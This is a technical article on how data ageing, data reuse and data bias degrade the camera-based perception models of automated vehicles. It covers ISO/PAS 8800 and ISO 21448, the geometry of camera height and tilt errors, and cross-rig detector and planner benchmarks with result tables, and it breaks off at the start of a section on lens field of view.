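# Data Ageing, Data Reuse and Data Bias in Vehicle Perception: How They Reduce Safety and How They Are Detected

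## How a gap in training data becomes a hazard on the road

Cars with driver assistance or automated driving carry cameras, and onboard software called the perception model uses the images to work out where other road users are, where the lanes run and which signs apply. In most current systems, this model is a deep neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers. Engineers train it on examples rather than writing rules for recognising a pedestrian. They collect a large set of recorded images, have people label the pedestrians, cars and signs in them, and run a training procedure that adjusts the numbers until the network's output agrees with the labels.

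The finished model's performance therefore depends on the recordings. Recording and labelling are expensive, so manufacturers have good reason to reuse old images for new vehicles. Those images may come from a camera in another position, an older sensor, roads that have since changed, or only one country. The images the model receives in traffic then differ from those it was trained on, and it may miss objects or put them in the wrong place. Engineers call this general problem distribution shift. ISO/PAS 8800, a safety specification for road vehicles, lists data ageing, data reuse and data bias as three factors behind it.

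### What goes in and what comes out

The input comes from the camera rig, which is the full set of cameras on a vehicle with their positions, directions and lenses. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil et al., 2025) lists rigs with one to twelve cameras. Each camera is described by its extrinsics, which give its position and orientation on the vehicle, and its intrinsics, which give its internal optical geometry, such as the focal length. Moving a camera from behind the windscreen of a van to the same place in a low sports car changes its extrinsics but not its intrinsics.

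*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example for BSI, the British standards body, describes how a traffic sign detector processes an image. Software first evens out the light levels, removes sensor noise and resizes the image. The network then draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each object it finds and assigns a class such as "stop sign". The results go into a database of objects, together with data from other channels, and the car's decision software uses this database to work out whether to brake, steer or carry on. A detection error can leave an object out of the database, add one that does not exist, or put a real one in the wrong place. Many newer models output a position in metres around the car instead of a flat rectangle, because the decision software ultimately needs that position.

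Researchers usually summarise these errors in two scores. One is mean average precision, or mAP, which combines missed objects and false detections. Each detection is first compared with the labels. In a flat image, the usual test is the overlap between the predicted box and the labelled one, calculated as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes 100 pixels square, one shifted sideways by 20 pixels, share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so the overlap is 0.67. A detection counts as correct if the overlap passes a threshold, often 0.5. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the model found. The model also assigns a confidence to each detection, and accepting less confident detections finds more of the real objects but also produces more false alarms. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision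 against recall as the confidence cut-off changes. mAP is the mean of average precision over all object classes, on a scale from 0 to 1 or, more often, from 0 to 100.

Translation error, or mATE, is the average distance in metres between where a detected object is and where the model places it. Under the scoring rules of nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 urban scenes from Boston and Singapore, a detection enters this average only if it lies within 2 m of a real object. If a model places a pedestrian 5 m too far away, the mistake counts as a missed pedestrian and a false one, which lowers mAP but doesn't add a large error to mATE. The two scores therefore have to be read together.

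Safety requirements and perception metrics use different units. Hawkins starts with three safety requirements: the model must detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one stands within 80 m, must rarely report one that is not there, and must place it within 1.2 m of its true position. Hawkins then translates all three into a single condition, a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90. Hawkins points out that someone still has to show that a model which meets this condition also meets the three requirements, since mAP is based on overlap in pixels, not distance in metres.

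### A chain from data to collision

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), better known as ISO 21448, deals with vehicle systems that work as built and still behave dangerously. The older safety standard for vehicle electronics, ISO 26262, deals with faults, such as a failed chip or a programming error. The introduction to ISO 21448 lists "the inability of the function to correctly perceive the environment" among the causes of dangerous behaviour and adds that such causes matter particularly where a function uses machine learning. The standard also covers a camera's mounting point and the optics of the windscreen.

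A functional insufficiency is a limitation in a specification or in performance that can contribute to a hazard even though nothing has broken. It has no effect until a triggering condition, some circumstance on the road, leads to a wrong output, which ISO 21448 calls an output insufficiency. The wrong output may then lead to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle, and in some surroundings that behaviour causes harm. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at Bosch, 2023) traces the functional insufficiencies of a neural network back to their sources. It calls each source a safety concern and lists fourteen, several of them in the data.

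*What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example that can be used to trace the whole chain from a gap in training data to a hazard on the road. An automated car drives down a straight inner-city street with vehicles parked along the kerb. A pedestrian is about to step into the road between two of them.

Nobody who specified the system listed hidden areas between parked vehicles as something the car has to take into account, so nobody asked for them in the training data. The data problem is that the images contain no labelled examples of these areas. The resulting functional insufficiency, in the analysis of Nolte and colleagues, is that the car cannot correctly predict what a hidden pedestrian will do. The equivalent weakness in a perception model is that it seldom detects a person when only the head and shoulders are visible. Every car of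 the series has that weakness from the day of delivery, but it does no harm on an empty street. The triggering condition is the presence of a pedestrian in such a gap. The output insufficiency is an object list that includes the parked vehicles but not the pedestrian. The hazardous behaviour is that the car then keeps to its lane at a speed from which it cannot stop in time, and it hits the pedestrian. The dataset must therefore contain labelled hidden areas.

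The car in this example behaves hazardously by failing to slow down. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) stress in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* that such omissions make up an important share of hazardous behaviours. They also note that ISO 21448 uses "hazardous behaviour" to define triggering conditions and functional insufficiencies but never defines the term itself. They define it as behaviour that can lead to a hazard and, following an older ISO guide, define a hazard as a potential source of harm. A manufacturer needs to know what to count before it can quantify the risk from a data gap. That risk depends partly on the probability of meeting the triggering condition, so a model that fails on half-hidden pedestrians is a greater risk in a city centre than on a motorway.

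The chain from data gap to hazard can also be interrupted at any step. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of a road sign that orders drivers to stop but was missing from the training data. If the model mistakes it for a different sign that also means stop, its output is wrong but the car still behaves correctly. Lydia Gauerhof, also of Bosch, writes in the University of York's *Data suitability* (2021) that a later component tracking objects over time may flag an implausible detection, and one that merges several sensors may correct a wrong position. A camera also delivers many frames of the same stop sign as the car approaches, and the decision software does not need every one, which is why Hawkins's requirement is set at 95% of frames.

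Data gaps weaken this last protection more than random misses at the same rate would. If a detector missed 5% of frames purely at random, it would miss ten in a row about once in ten trillion sequences. But misses caused by a data gap tend to repeat. In Gauerhof's example, a model trained on too few images of pedestrians in shorts is more likely to miss them. The clothing stays the same from frame to frame, so the model is more likely to miss the same pedestrian again. A second camera does not help much either if its model learned from the same images.

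### The three factors in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to systems that contain machine learning. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 proposes a causal model for the sources of functional insufficiencies and devotes a clause to data. The two earlier standards still cover hazard analysis for the vehicle.

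*From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026) sets out the three factors that, according to the specification, limit a dataset's suitability. Data ageing is the loss of suitability caused by changes in the world since the recording. A dataset recorded before rental e-scooters appeared contains none, however carefully its makers labelled it. Data reuse means using data recorded for one vehicle or system to train or test another. It causes problems where the sensor set-up or calibration differs, as when a manufacturer trains a delivery van's model on images from a saloon. Data bias is the over- or under-representation of places, people, objects or conditions that the system will meet. Abrecht and colleagues mention wheelchair users, who are rarer on the street than people on foot and so rarer in any dataset that just records what passes.

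The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is designed to work, and it limits what the system will meet. A lack of snow in the dataset is not a defect if the system switches itself off when snow falls, but it is one if the maker sells the car for winter use in Norway.

Abrecht and colleagues make a similar division from an engineering perspective. Their fourteen concerns include distributional shift over time, susceptibility to data biases, and domain mismatch, where the development data differ from what the model processes in operation, for example because they come from other cameras or regions. They acknowledge that data from other sources can also help, since training images from several sensor types and mounting positions provide natural variety, and testing a model on them shows how robust it is. Such data cause harm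 when they are used without regard to how they differ from the operational data.

Against these weaknesses the specification sets a dataset lifecycle. Abbaspour and colleagues describe six phases:

- requirements, which state what the dataset must contain and trace each demand to a safety requirement of the AI system or to the ODD
- design, which plans how to collect, generate and structure the data
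- implementation, the actual recording, generation and labelling
- verification, a check of the dataset against its stated requirements
- validation, a check that it serves its intended use
- maintenance, which keeps it up to date while vehicles are on the road

Safety analyses accompany the first three phases. The specification also names properties that a safe dataset should have: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Independence means that no information leaks between the training and test images. Such a leak happens when neighbouring frames of one video end up in both sets. Temporality relates most directly to ageing. Completeness and representativeness relate to bias, and representativeness also relates to reuse if one takes it to include the camera.

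One dataset can suffer from ageing, reuse and bias, and Hawkins's example shows two of these and possibly the third. The target vehicle will drive in Britain, but the training data are reused and regionally biased: about 52,000 images in 43 classes of traffic sign, recorded on German roads with a different camera from the vehicle's. Some classes, such as warnings of particular wild animals, are under-represented, and too few images show heavy rain. Hawkins does not discuss age, but the size and number of classes match the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which dates from 2011. If that is the source, the images were about fourteen years old when the example appeared.

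The remedies in the example differ in strength. The team removes German signs that do not exist in Britain, merges the rare animal warnings into one class and adds artificial rain. For the camera, Hawkins argues that the new one performs comparably to the old one and has the same resolution. But under a note to the same requirement, the images should also reflect the camera's mounting position on the vehicle, which Hawkins does not address. This may be enough to illustrate the procedure, but in a real safety case it would leave open whether a sign that the old camera recorded from one height looks the same from another.

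### Distribution shift in formal terms

The training data are samples from a joint distribution p(x, y), which states how probable each combination of an image *x* and its correct labels *y* is. Standard machine learning assumes that the images on the road come from the same distribution. Distribution shift means that the training and deployment distributions differ. Since p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x) = p(y) · p(x|y), the difference can lie in different factors, and three cases have their own names.

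In the first case, called covariate shift, the distribution of the images, p(x), changes while the right answer for any given image stays the same. Data reuse tends to cause it because a different camera captures the same street with different colours, sharpness and viewpoint. Regional bias also causes it because houses, vegetation and light differ between regions.

Data bias typically causes label shift, a change in p(y), the frequency of the labels. If wheelchair users make up one in ten thousand of the people in the training images but one in a hundred of those outside a hospital, a model that has learned how rare they are will tend to choose another label in doubtful cases. Ageing also causes label shift when a type of vehicle becomes common after the data was recorded.

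The most damaging case is concept shift, in which p(y|x), the correct label for a given image, changes and the model's old answer becomes wrong. Ageing causes it when an authority changes the meaning of a sign or road marking. Reuse can also cause it when the label includes a distance. For example, a pedestrian 25 m away can fill as many pixels through a longer lens as one 20 m away did through the old lens, so a model trained with the old lens will output 20 m.

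So each factor only tends to cause a particular type of shift, and a single new camera can change both p(x) and p(y|x). The distinction still matters for detection, because engineers can find a change in p(x) without labels, by comparing new images with old ones. If p(y|x) changes while the images still look familiar, engineers can't find the change until someone correctly labels new recordings.

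The test data need the same scrutiny, because engineers commonly split one set of recordings into training and test data, which then share the same camera, years and towns. Abrecht and colleagues note that if the test data don't match the target domain, nobody can accurately estimate performance in the field. The model may score well on the test and still fail on the road.

### When a lower score is a danger

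When engineers test on the right images and the score has dropped, whether the drop is a hazard depends on what the model now gets wrong. Ordinary training and scoring treat every example alike, but Abrecht and colleagues note that safety engineering considers the severity of a mistake as well as its frequency: mistaking a person for road surface is worse than mistaking a bus for a truck, and nearby objects usually matter more than distant ones. The same loss of mAP can come from errors on cars that the vehicle will not reach for ten seconds or on pedestrians at the next crossing. The average can also stay high while the model fails on difficult objects, if the test set is full of large, unobstructed ones.

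Stopping distance offers a way to tell these cases apart. A car that travels at speed *v* first covers some ground while the system reacts, for a delay *t*, and then brakes at a deceleration *a*. The total is

d = v·t + v² / (2a)

This example assumes a delay of 0.5 s and firm braking on a good surface, at 6 m/s². At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), the car travels 7 m before the brakes act and 16 m while braking, about 23 m in all. At 70 km/h, it travels 10 m before the brakes act and 31.5 m while braking, about 41 m in all.

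A model might reliably detect pedestrians up to 45 m away on the vehicle it was trained for, but only up to 30 m away on a new one. At 50 km/h the loss is tolerable because the car can still stop with 7 m to spare. At 70 km/h the old range was just enough, but the new one is 11 m too short, and the car would still be travelling at about 42 km/h when it reached the pedestrian. With these values, the shorter range lowers the maximum speed at which the car can stop in time from about 73 km/h to about 58 km/h. The model and its score are the same at both speeds, and whether the loss is acceptable depends only on the ODD.

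If rain or worn tyres reduce braking to 4 m/s², the car needs 31 m to stop from 50 km/h, so the 30 m range is too short at that speed too. Errors in estimated position also reduce the margin, which is 7 m at 50 km/h on the good surface. A model that places a pedestrian 8 m too far away uses up all of it if the car brakes as late as the estimated distance allows.

Hawkins reasons in this direction when deriving the 80 m for stop signs from the vehicle's highest possible speed and its worst braking on a poor road. Few published measurements of perception models include such a calculation, and the standards do not yet provide a general method for making one. Nolte and colleagues observe that ISO/PAS 8800 requires traceability from the safety of the vehicle down to that of its AI components but gives no specific method for it. A drop of ten points in mAP after a change of camera therefore shows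 that something is wrong with the model, but to learn whether the car is still safe at 70 km/h, an engineer has to find out which objects the model now misses and at what distance.

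## Images recorded from a different camera position

A carmaker that has recorded and labelled a large dataset with an SUV will want to use it for its small cars too. Even if the lenses and image sensors are identical, the small car's front camera may sit half a metre lower and its side cameras closer together, so every object appears in a slightly different part of the image. An image contains no distances, so a perception model has to infer them from where an object appears and how large it looks. A model trained on the SUV's images has learned that relation for the SUV's camera positions, and it is less accurate on the small car. Engineers call this loss of accuracy the cross-rig gap.

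### How height and tilt change a distance estimate

Suppose the road is flat and the camera looks straight ahead. The horizon then lies in some image row *v*₀, and an object standing on the road touches it in a lower row *v*. The line of sight from the camera to that contact point drops by the camera's height *H* over the distance *Z*. Inside the camera, the same line drops by *v* − *v*₀ pixels over the focal length *f*, which engineers also express in pixels. The two triangles have the same shape, so (*v* − *v*₀)/*f* = *H*/*Z*, and therefore

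Z = fH / (v − v₀)

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a camera 1.6 m above the road, an object 20 m away touches the road 80 pixels below the horizon in the image. If the camera is lowered to 1.1 m, the same object touches the road only 55 pixels below the horizon. A model trained on images from 1.6 m has learned that 55 pixels correspond to 1,000 × 1.6 / 55, or 29 m, so it outputs 29 m instead of 20 m. Its estimates are too long by the same factor, 1.45, at every distance.

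Moving the camera up reverses the error. A model trained at 1.1 m and installed at 1.6 m would estimate a distance of 20 m as 14 m, and the car would brake too early. That can annoy the driver and surprise the driver behind, but a lower camera is more dangerous to a pedestrian ahead. With the braking values used earlier, a car at 50 km/h needs 23 m to stop. If a car with the lower camera reacts when the estimated distance is 23 m, the true distance is 16 m. Unless it brakes harder than planned, it reaches the pedestrian at about 33 km/h.

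Tilt affects the distance estimate differently. From a camera 1.5 m up, the line of sight to a point 30 m away slopes down by 2.9°. If the camera points 1° further down than the model assumes, everything appears higher in the image, and the same point seems to lie only 1.9° below the horizon. The formula then gives 46 m. If the camera points 1° too far up, it gives 22 m. These errors grow quickly with distance. With the same 1° error, a point 10 m away is estimated at 11 m or 9 m, and a point 60 m away at 200 m or 35 m. Beyond 86 m, a camera pointing 1° too far down puts the contact point above the assumed horizon, where the formula gives no valid distance.

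Moving a camera forward should have a much smaller effect. A camera 1 m further forward is 1 m closer to everything ahead, so a model that reports distances from a fixed point on the car should be wrong by about 1 m. Measurements on real models only partly agree with this, because the formula describes a model that uses only the contact row and is not given the camera's new position. Many models use other cues, and many receive the camera's calibration.

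### Which cues the networks use

*How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?* (van Dijk and de Croon, 2019) is an early study of the cues that networks use to estimate distance. It tested four networks that work from one image without any calibration. Cars were cut out of street scenes from KITTI, a public driving dataset, and pasted into other scenes at up to three times their original distance. In one series, the car shrank and moved up towards the horizon, as it would on a real road. In the second, it moved but kept its size, and in the third, it shrank but stayed at the same height in the image. The networks could still roughly estimate the distance when only the position changed, but none of the four estimates changed when only the size did.

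These networks therefore behaved much like the formula, so their estimates depended on the camera's tilt. To imitate a tilt of two or three degrees, van Dijk and de Croon cropped the images up to 30 pixels higher or lower. The estimates of all four networks reflected the change but understated it. Van Dijk and de Croon also tested one network, MonoDepth, on unmodified images in which the car pitched naturally. When the true horizon moved by 10 pixels, the horizon in the estimated depth moved by about 6. By the formula, a network that corrects for 60% of a 1° tilt would still estimate a distance of 30 m as 35 m.

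The four networks are old and output a distance for each pixel instead of a list of objects, but a newer experiment on object detectors found errors in the same direction. In *CHARM3R*, Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained GUP Net, which detects cars in 3D from a single image, on scenes from the driving simulator CARLA with the camera at car height. They then tested it with the camera 0.70 m lower, as on a small delivery robot, and 0.76 m higher, as on a truck. Average precision fell from 53.8 to 9.5 with the lower camera and to 7.2 with the higher one.

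To find the cause, the researchers replaced one part of the detector's output at a time with the true value. Correcting the object dimensions made almost no difference. Correcting depth alone raised the scores to 34.8 and 39.0, more than any other single correction. The detector placed objects an average of 0.53 m too far away with the lower camera and 0.63 m too close with the higher one.

The average errors are in the direction the formula predicts but differ in size. For a camera that drops by 0.70 m from a height of 1.6 m, the formula gives an estimated distance of almost 36 m for an object 20 m away. The averages cover only objects that the detector had correctly outlined in the flat image, and errors in opposite directions cancel in them. Even so, the detector probably also relies on other cues, such as apparent size. The score fell steeply partly because the test is strict. The predicted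 and true boxes must share 70% of their combined volume, so a box around a car 4 m long fails once it is 0.7 m out along the car's length. With a threshold of 50%, the score fell from 76.5 to about 41 at both heights, which is still a serious loss but a smaller one than the headline figures suggest.

### What correct calibration can and cannot repair

A carmaker knows where it mounts its cameras, so the software can in principle put the new height into the formula and get the right distance. Kumar and colleagues built this into their detector, CHARM3R. It estimates the image row in which an object meets the road, calculates a distance from that row and the camera height, and averages the result with the distance that the network has learned to estimate directly. Averaging helps because the two estimates err in opposite directions. With the lower camera, distances were 0.53 m too long on average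 in a version that used only the direct estimate, and 0.80 m too short in one that used only the ground-based estimate.

The average error of the combined estimate was less than 0.1 m at both heights, but removing the average error does not remove the scatter of individual errors. The detection score rose from 9.5 to 19.5 with the lower camera and from 7.2 to 27.3 with the higher one. GUP Net scored 71.0 and 62.3 when trained at the matching camera height, so CHARM3R recovered only about a sixth of the loss with the lower camera and a little over a third with the higher one.

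The ground-based estimate uses the correct camera height, so its error is surprising. Kumar and colleagues derive the error mathematically, but they omit a term from the denominator that would cancel the error exactly. A more likely cause is that the network was trained at one camera height and predicts the wrong contact row when the camera moves.

Other models take the calibration as an additional input and learn how to use it, which creates a second way to fail. Klinghoffer, Philion and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint Robustness in Bird’s Eye View Segmentation*, found an early example in Cross View Transformers, a network that marks the areas occupied by vehicles on an overhead map. They trained it on real images from one front camera and tested it on photorealistic simulated images from other positions. They scored it by the overlap between the predicted and true areas, from 0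 to 1.

The overlap was 0.170 at the original camera position. It fell to 0.094 when the camera was raised by 0.2 m and to 0.003 when it was raised by 0.8 m. Changing the pitch by 5° reduced it to 0.037 in one direction and 0.016 in the other. Moving the camera 1.5 m along the car reduced it to 0.017, although simple geometry would predict only a modest error.

Klinghoffer and colleagues then gave the network the new camera's images with the old camera's extrinsics. Although these extrinsics were wrong for the new camera, the overlap rose to 0.175 and 0.170 for the two raised cameras, to 0.156 for the one moved along the car, and to 0.141 and 0.076 for the two 5° tilts. Most of the original loss therefore came from calibration values that were absent from the training data. In a separate experiment, they trained the network in a simulator where the extrinsics never varied, and it learned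 to ignore them. Its accuracy still fell when the camera moved, and only the change in the images can have caused that drop.

The new images may still be harmful despite the near-complete recovery with false extrinsics. A network with an overlap of 0.170 already places vehicles only roughly, so an additional error in distance has little effect. The experiment suggests that if a model gets worse on a new vehicle, engineers can run it once with the true calibration and once with the old one to see which of the two causes has the larger effect.

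### The same streets from an SUV and a small car

Klinghoffer and Kumar each moved a single camera, but a change of vehicle usually moves the whole rig. Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of moving a complete rig in *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*, a Mercedes-Benz study. No public dataset of real roads has the same drive recorded by two full camera rigs at different heights, so they used the CARLA simulator to create a dataset called CamShift. It has 700 scenes for training and 150 for testing, and the test scenes come from different towns than the training scenes.

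Two sets of six cameras recorded every scene at the same time, and each set covered the full circle around the car. One set was positioned as on an SUV. The other was positioned as on a subcompact car, with the cameras 50 cm lower, the front and rear cameras 90 cm closer together, and the left and right cameras 20 cm closer together. Traffic, weather, lenses and image sensors were identical, so any difference in accuracy comes from the camera positions.

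Embacher and colleagues trained six detectors on each rig and tested them on both. Detectors scored an average of 19.6 mAP points lower when they were trained on the other rig instead of the one used in the test. The loss was 18.5 points on the subcompact and 20.8 on the SUV, so neither rig is simply better for collecting training data. These comparisons have to use the same test rig because low cameras are at a disadvantage even with matching training data. Detectors trained and tested on the subcompact scored 3.4 points lower than those trained and tested on the SUV, because parked cars hide more of the street from the lower cameras.

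The average conceals large differences between the detectors. The table gives the results on the subcompact.

| Detector | mAP, trained on subcompact | mAP, trained on SUV | Loss in points | Rise in translation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-S | 56.6 | 48.8 | 7.8 | 0.13 m |
| BEVFormer | 61.1 | 50.8 | 10.3 | 0.16 m |
| BEVDet | 41.9 | 29.4 | 12.5 | 0.43 m |
| DETR3D | 46.1 | 29.7 | 16.4 | 0.22 m |
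| PETR | 43.6 | 14.9 | 28.7 | 0.51 m |
| StreamPETR | 52.7 | 17.3 | 35.4 | 0.61 m |

All six use the camera calibration in some form, and the differences probably lie in how they use it. BEVFormer starts from a fixed grid of cells on the ground around the car. For each cell, it uses the calibration to calculate where the cell appears in the images and gathers visual features from around that point. When a camera moves, the sampling point in the image moves with it, but the cell stays in place. BEVDet instead estimates a depth for each part of the image and projects the features onto the grid, so if the depth estimate becomes wrong, the features end up in the wrong cell.

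Instead of using a grid, the other three detectors start with a list of candidate objects and adjust each candidate's position in several steps. Embacher and colleagues suspect that these steps become tuned to the camera rig used in training. PETR and StreamPETR also attach an encoding of 3D position to every image feature, which seems to make them depend even more on those camera positions.

These explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them separately by changing one element of a detector at a time. Image resolution cannot account for the result, since DETR3D used the same resolution as BEVFormer and lost about twice as much. Memory of earlier frames did not help, since StreamPETR and BEVFormer, which use it, both lost slightly more than PETR and BEVFormer-S, their counterparts without it. Like the misses from other data gaps, these errors repeat from frame to frame.

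Translation error rose by 0.34 m on average, from about 0.60 m to 0.94 m. The measure excludes objects misplaced by more than 2 m, so any increase would seem small next to a stopping distance of 23 m. Among the detections that still counted, the average error reached 1.25 m for PETR and 1.22 m for StreamPETR, not much better than the 1.33 m that would result from scattering positions evenly within 2 m of the true position. The scores do not show whether the remaining objects went undetected or appeared several metres from their true positions.

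### Sports cars, trucks and fire engines

A manufacturer of vans or trucks may face a larger shift than the 50 cm between two passenger cars. *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception* (Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Porsche, covers a wider range by replaying 115 CARLA scenes for 14 camera rigs. Nine are complete designs for SUVs, sports cars, a fire engine and a heavy goods vehicle, with four to ten cameras each. The other five are variants of the first SUV rig, made by changing the cameras' position, direction, field of view or number.

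They trained four detectors (BEVDet, PETR, Fast-BEV and a camera-only version of BEVFusion) on one rig at a time and tested them on the others. The results form a transfer matrix, with a row for each training rig and a column for each test rig. Each cell contains the relative loss

(mAP on the training rig − mAP on the test rig) / mAP on the training rig

A value of 0 means no loss, and a value of 1 means the detector no longer finds anything. Unlike the CamShift comparison, this one does not correct for how hard detection is on the test rig itself. If a sports car with four cameras captures less of the street, the objects missing from its images count as a transfer loss.

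The largest losses came with fields of view that were absent from the training data, where BEVDet, BEVFusion and PETR failed almost completely. Field of view is a property of the lens and enters the distance formula through *f*, just as height enters through *H*. Fast-BEV and PETR also had similarly large losses on the fire engine and heavy goods vehicle rigs, which combine unusual heights with a mixture of lenses.

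How much camera position matters relative to direction and lens is less clear. Bader and colleagues fitted a measure of the difference between camera rigs to the observed losses. For the three detectors that the measure described well, the fit gave position by far the largest weight, and they conclude that position matters most. But the weights multiply quantities in different units, such as lengths and angles, so they are not directly comparable. In their own check, the measure ranked the losses of BEVDet and BEVFusion about as well without position, but much worse without field of view. Position was clearly decisive only for PETR, which is consistent with its large loss on CamShift.

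Bader and colleagues trained BEVFusion on a mixture of six rigs, with no more images in total than for a single rig, and tested it on three others. Compared with training on the target rig, it lost 38% of its mAP on an SUV with seven cameras, 71% on a sports car and 48% on the heavy goods vehicle. This was better than the average result from training on a single rig, but worse than training on the best-matching one. A manufacturer with a limited budget might therefore gain more from using data from the most similar old vehicle than from mixing data from all its vehicles.

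These percentages are relative losses from a low starting point, so they may not carry over to a well-trained production model. Even when the training and test rigs matched, the best detector averaged an mAP of only 16, compared with 42 to 63 on CamShift, which has many more training scenes. I trust the pattern of the failures more than their exact size.

The two studies seem to disagree about BEVFormer. In their survey of earlier work, Bader and colleagues write that designs of this type rely on learned attention, which "can be more sensitive to rig changes", but the two BEVFormer variants were the most robust of the six on CamShift. Only the CamShift result is a measurement, since Bader and colleagues did not test BEVFormer. Their concern still has some basis, because BEVFormer calculates the centre of each sampling area from the calibration but learns how far around that centre to look.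 A new lens changes the size of everything in the image, so the learned offsets may no longer fit. CamShift kept the lenses and the number of cameras constant. The evidence therefore favours BEVFormer for a shift in position of about half a metre, but the question is open for a new lens or a different number of cameras.

The CamShift results do not cover tilt, because the two rigs differ only in position. Cameras on roadside masts, which wind and maintenance work can turn, give some indication of its effect. *BEVHeight++* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2023) simulated such disturbances with random changes in roll and pitch. The score of BEVDepth, a detector that builds on BEVDet and its depth estimates, fell from 42.0% to 5.5%. In a plot of objects' depth against their image row, the points from before and after the disturbance hardly overlapped. A mast camera looks down from much higher than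 a car's camera, so the figures do not transfer directly to cars, but the cause is the one in the formula.

### From a wrong position to a wrong path

End-to-end driving models use a single network to turn camera images into a path for the car to follow, so they make it easier to examine what the car would do, which a detection score does not show. *VR-Drive* (Cho, Kang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the surrounding vehicles have stopped at a traffic light. With the original cameras, a model called DiffusionDrive detects these vehicles and plans a safe path. With lowered cameras, it fails to detect them and plans a path into the vehicle in front.

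Cho and colleagues also published a benchmark for such cases. They used rendering software to turn recorded drives from nuScenes into the images that cameras in other positions would have captured. *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors* (Hashimoto, Goto and colleagues, 2026) used the benchmark to compare several planners, all trained on the original images. The table gives the planners' collision rates, the percentage of planned paths that would hit another road user in the recording.

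| Planner | Original | Pitch +5° | Pitch −10° | 1.0 m higher | 0.7 m lower | 1.0 m forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| SparseDrive | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| VR-Drive | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| World4Drive | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 1.29 | 5.44 | 6.40 |
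| Hashimoto and colleagues | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 5.21 |
| AD-MLP (no images) | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

DiffusionDrive's collision rate rose tenfold when the cameras were 1 m higher, and World4Drive's rose more than twentyfold when the cameras were 0.7 m lower. VR-Drive, which trains on additional views rendered from other camera positions, had the lowest collision rates of the planners that use images.

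Hashimoto and colleagues tried to make World4Drive more robust without such additional views by adding features from an existing large network trained to estimate 3D geometry from many kinds of images. This worked for changes in height, reducing the rate for lowered cameras from 5.44% to 0.46%. It helped little when the cameras were moved forward by 1 m. The planned path was then on average 6.6 m from the human driver's path, compared with 0.5 m for the original camera position.

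The cause turned out to be the calibration. Their planner estimates a depth *D* for each pixel (*u*, *v*) and converts it into a position in the car's coordinates:

p = R (K⁻¹ [u, v, 1]ᵀ · D) + d

Here *K* contains the camera's intrinsics, and *R* and *d* are its orientation and position on the car. The planner encodes *p* as a series of numbers and adds them to the image features. It was trained with one rig, so its training data contained only the patterns of positions that this rig produces. A new *d* shifts the position computed for every pixel, including those that the formula places correctly.

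To test this explanation, Hashimoto and colleagues kept the forward-shifted images but put the training-time extrinsics back into the position encoding. The collision rate fell from 5.21% to 0.29%, about the same as with the original cameras, and the average deviation from the driver's path fell from 6.6 m to 0.5 m. Restoring the values for only the four side cameras lowered the collision rate to 0.30%, whereas restoring those for only the front and rear cameras left it at 4.81%. Klinghoffer and colleagues had found the same effect three years earlier in a different kind of model. The false extrinsics are useful here for diagnosis, but as a permanent setting they would give the car positions that are wrong by the length of the shift.

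Raising the cameras by 1 m also changes *d* by 1 m for every pixel, yet the same planner then had a collision rate of only 0.42%. This remains unexplained. An unfamiliar position encoding can evidently make a plan fail, but the size of the shift does not predict when this will happen.

The benchmark's shifted images are synthetic, and rendering can blur or distort objects, particularly where the original cameras could not see a surface. Part of a planner's drop in performance may therefore come from poor images instead of the new viewpoint. For the forward shift, the test with restored extrinsics largely rules this out, because the planner did well on the same rendered images. No such test exists for the other shifts or planners. VR-Drive may also have an advantage, because its training had already exposed it to rendered images and their flaws.

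The last row of the table shows the second weakness. AD-MLP receives no camera images and plans only from data about the car's own motion, yet its collision rate of 0.19% is lower than that of several planners with six working cameras. Its average deviation from the driver's path, 0.29 m, is the smallest of all. In most recorded scenes, a car that continues as before will hit nothing, so the benchmark seldom requires a planner to detect anything. The car also never carries out its plan, so a small error cannot grow over the following seconds.

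A jump to 5% is still clear evidence of a fault, because the planner is then far worse than one without cameras. A low rate is much weaker evidence of safety. VAD's rate rose only from 0.22% to 0.26% when the cameras moved 1 m forward, but AD-MLP would have passed the same test without detecting any pedestrians.

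## Images recorded with older or different camera hardware

A new camera takes different pictures from the old one even if it sits in the same place on the car. Light passes through a lens and colour filters to the image sensor, software turns the sensor's readings into a picture, and a recorder usually compresses that picture before storing it. A new camera generation can alter each of these steps. Some alterations change the size at which objects appear in the image, so the model misjudges their distance. Others remove detail or colour, so the model misses objects it would otherwise have found.

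### Lens and field of view

The lens determines how large an object appears. For an image *W* pixels wide and a lens without distortion, the focal length in pixels follows from the horizontal field of view *θ*:

f = W / (2 tan(θ/2))

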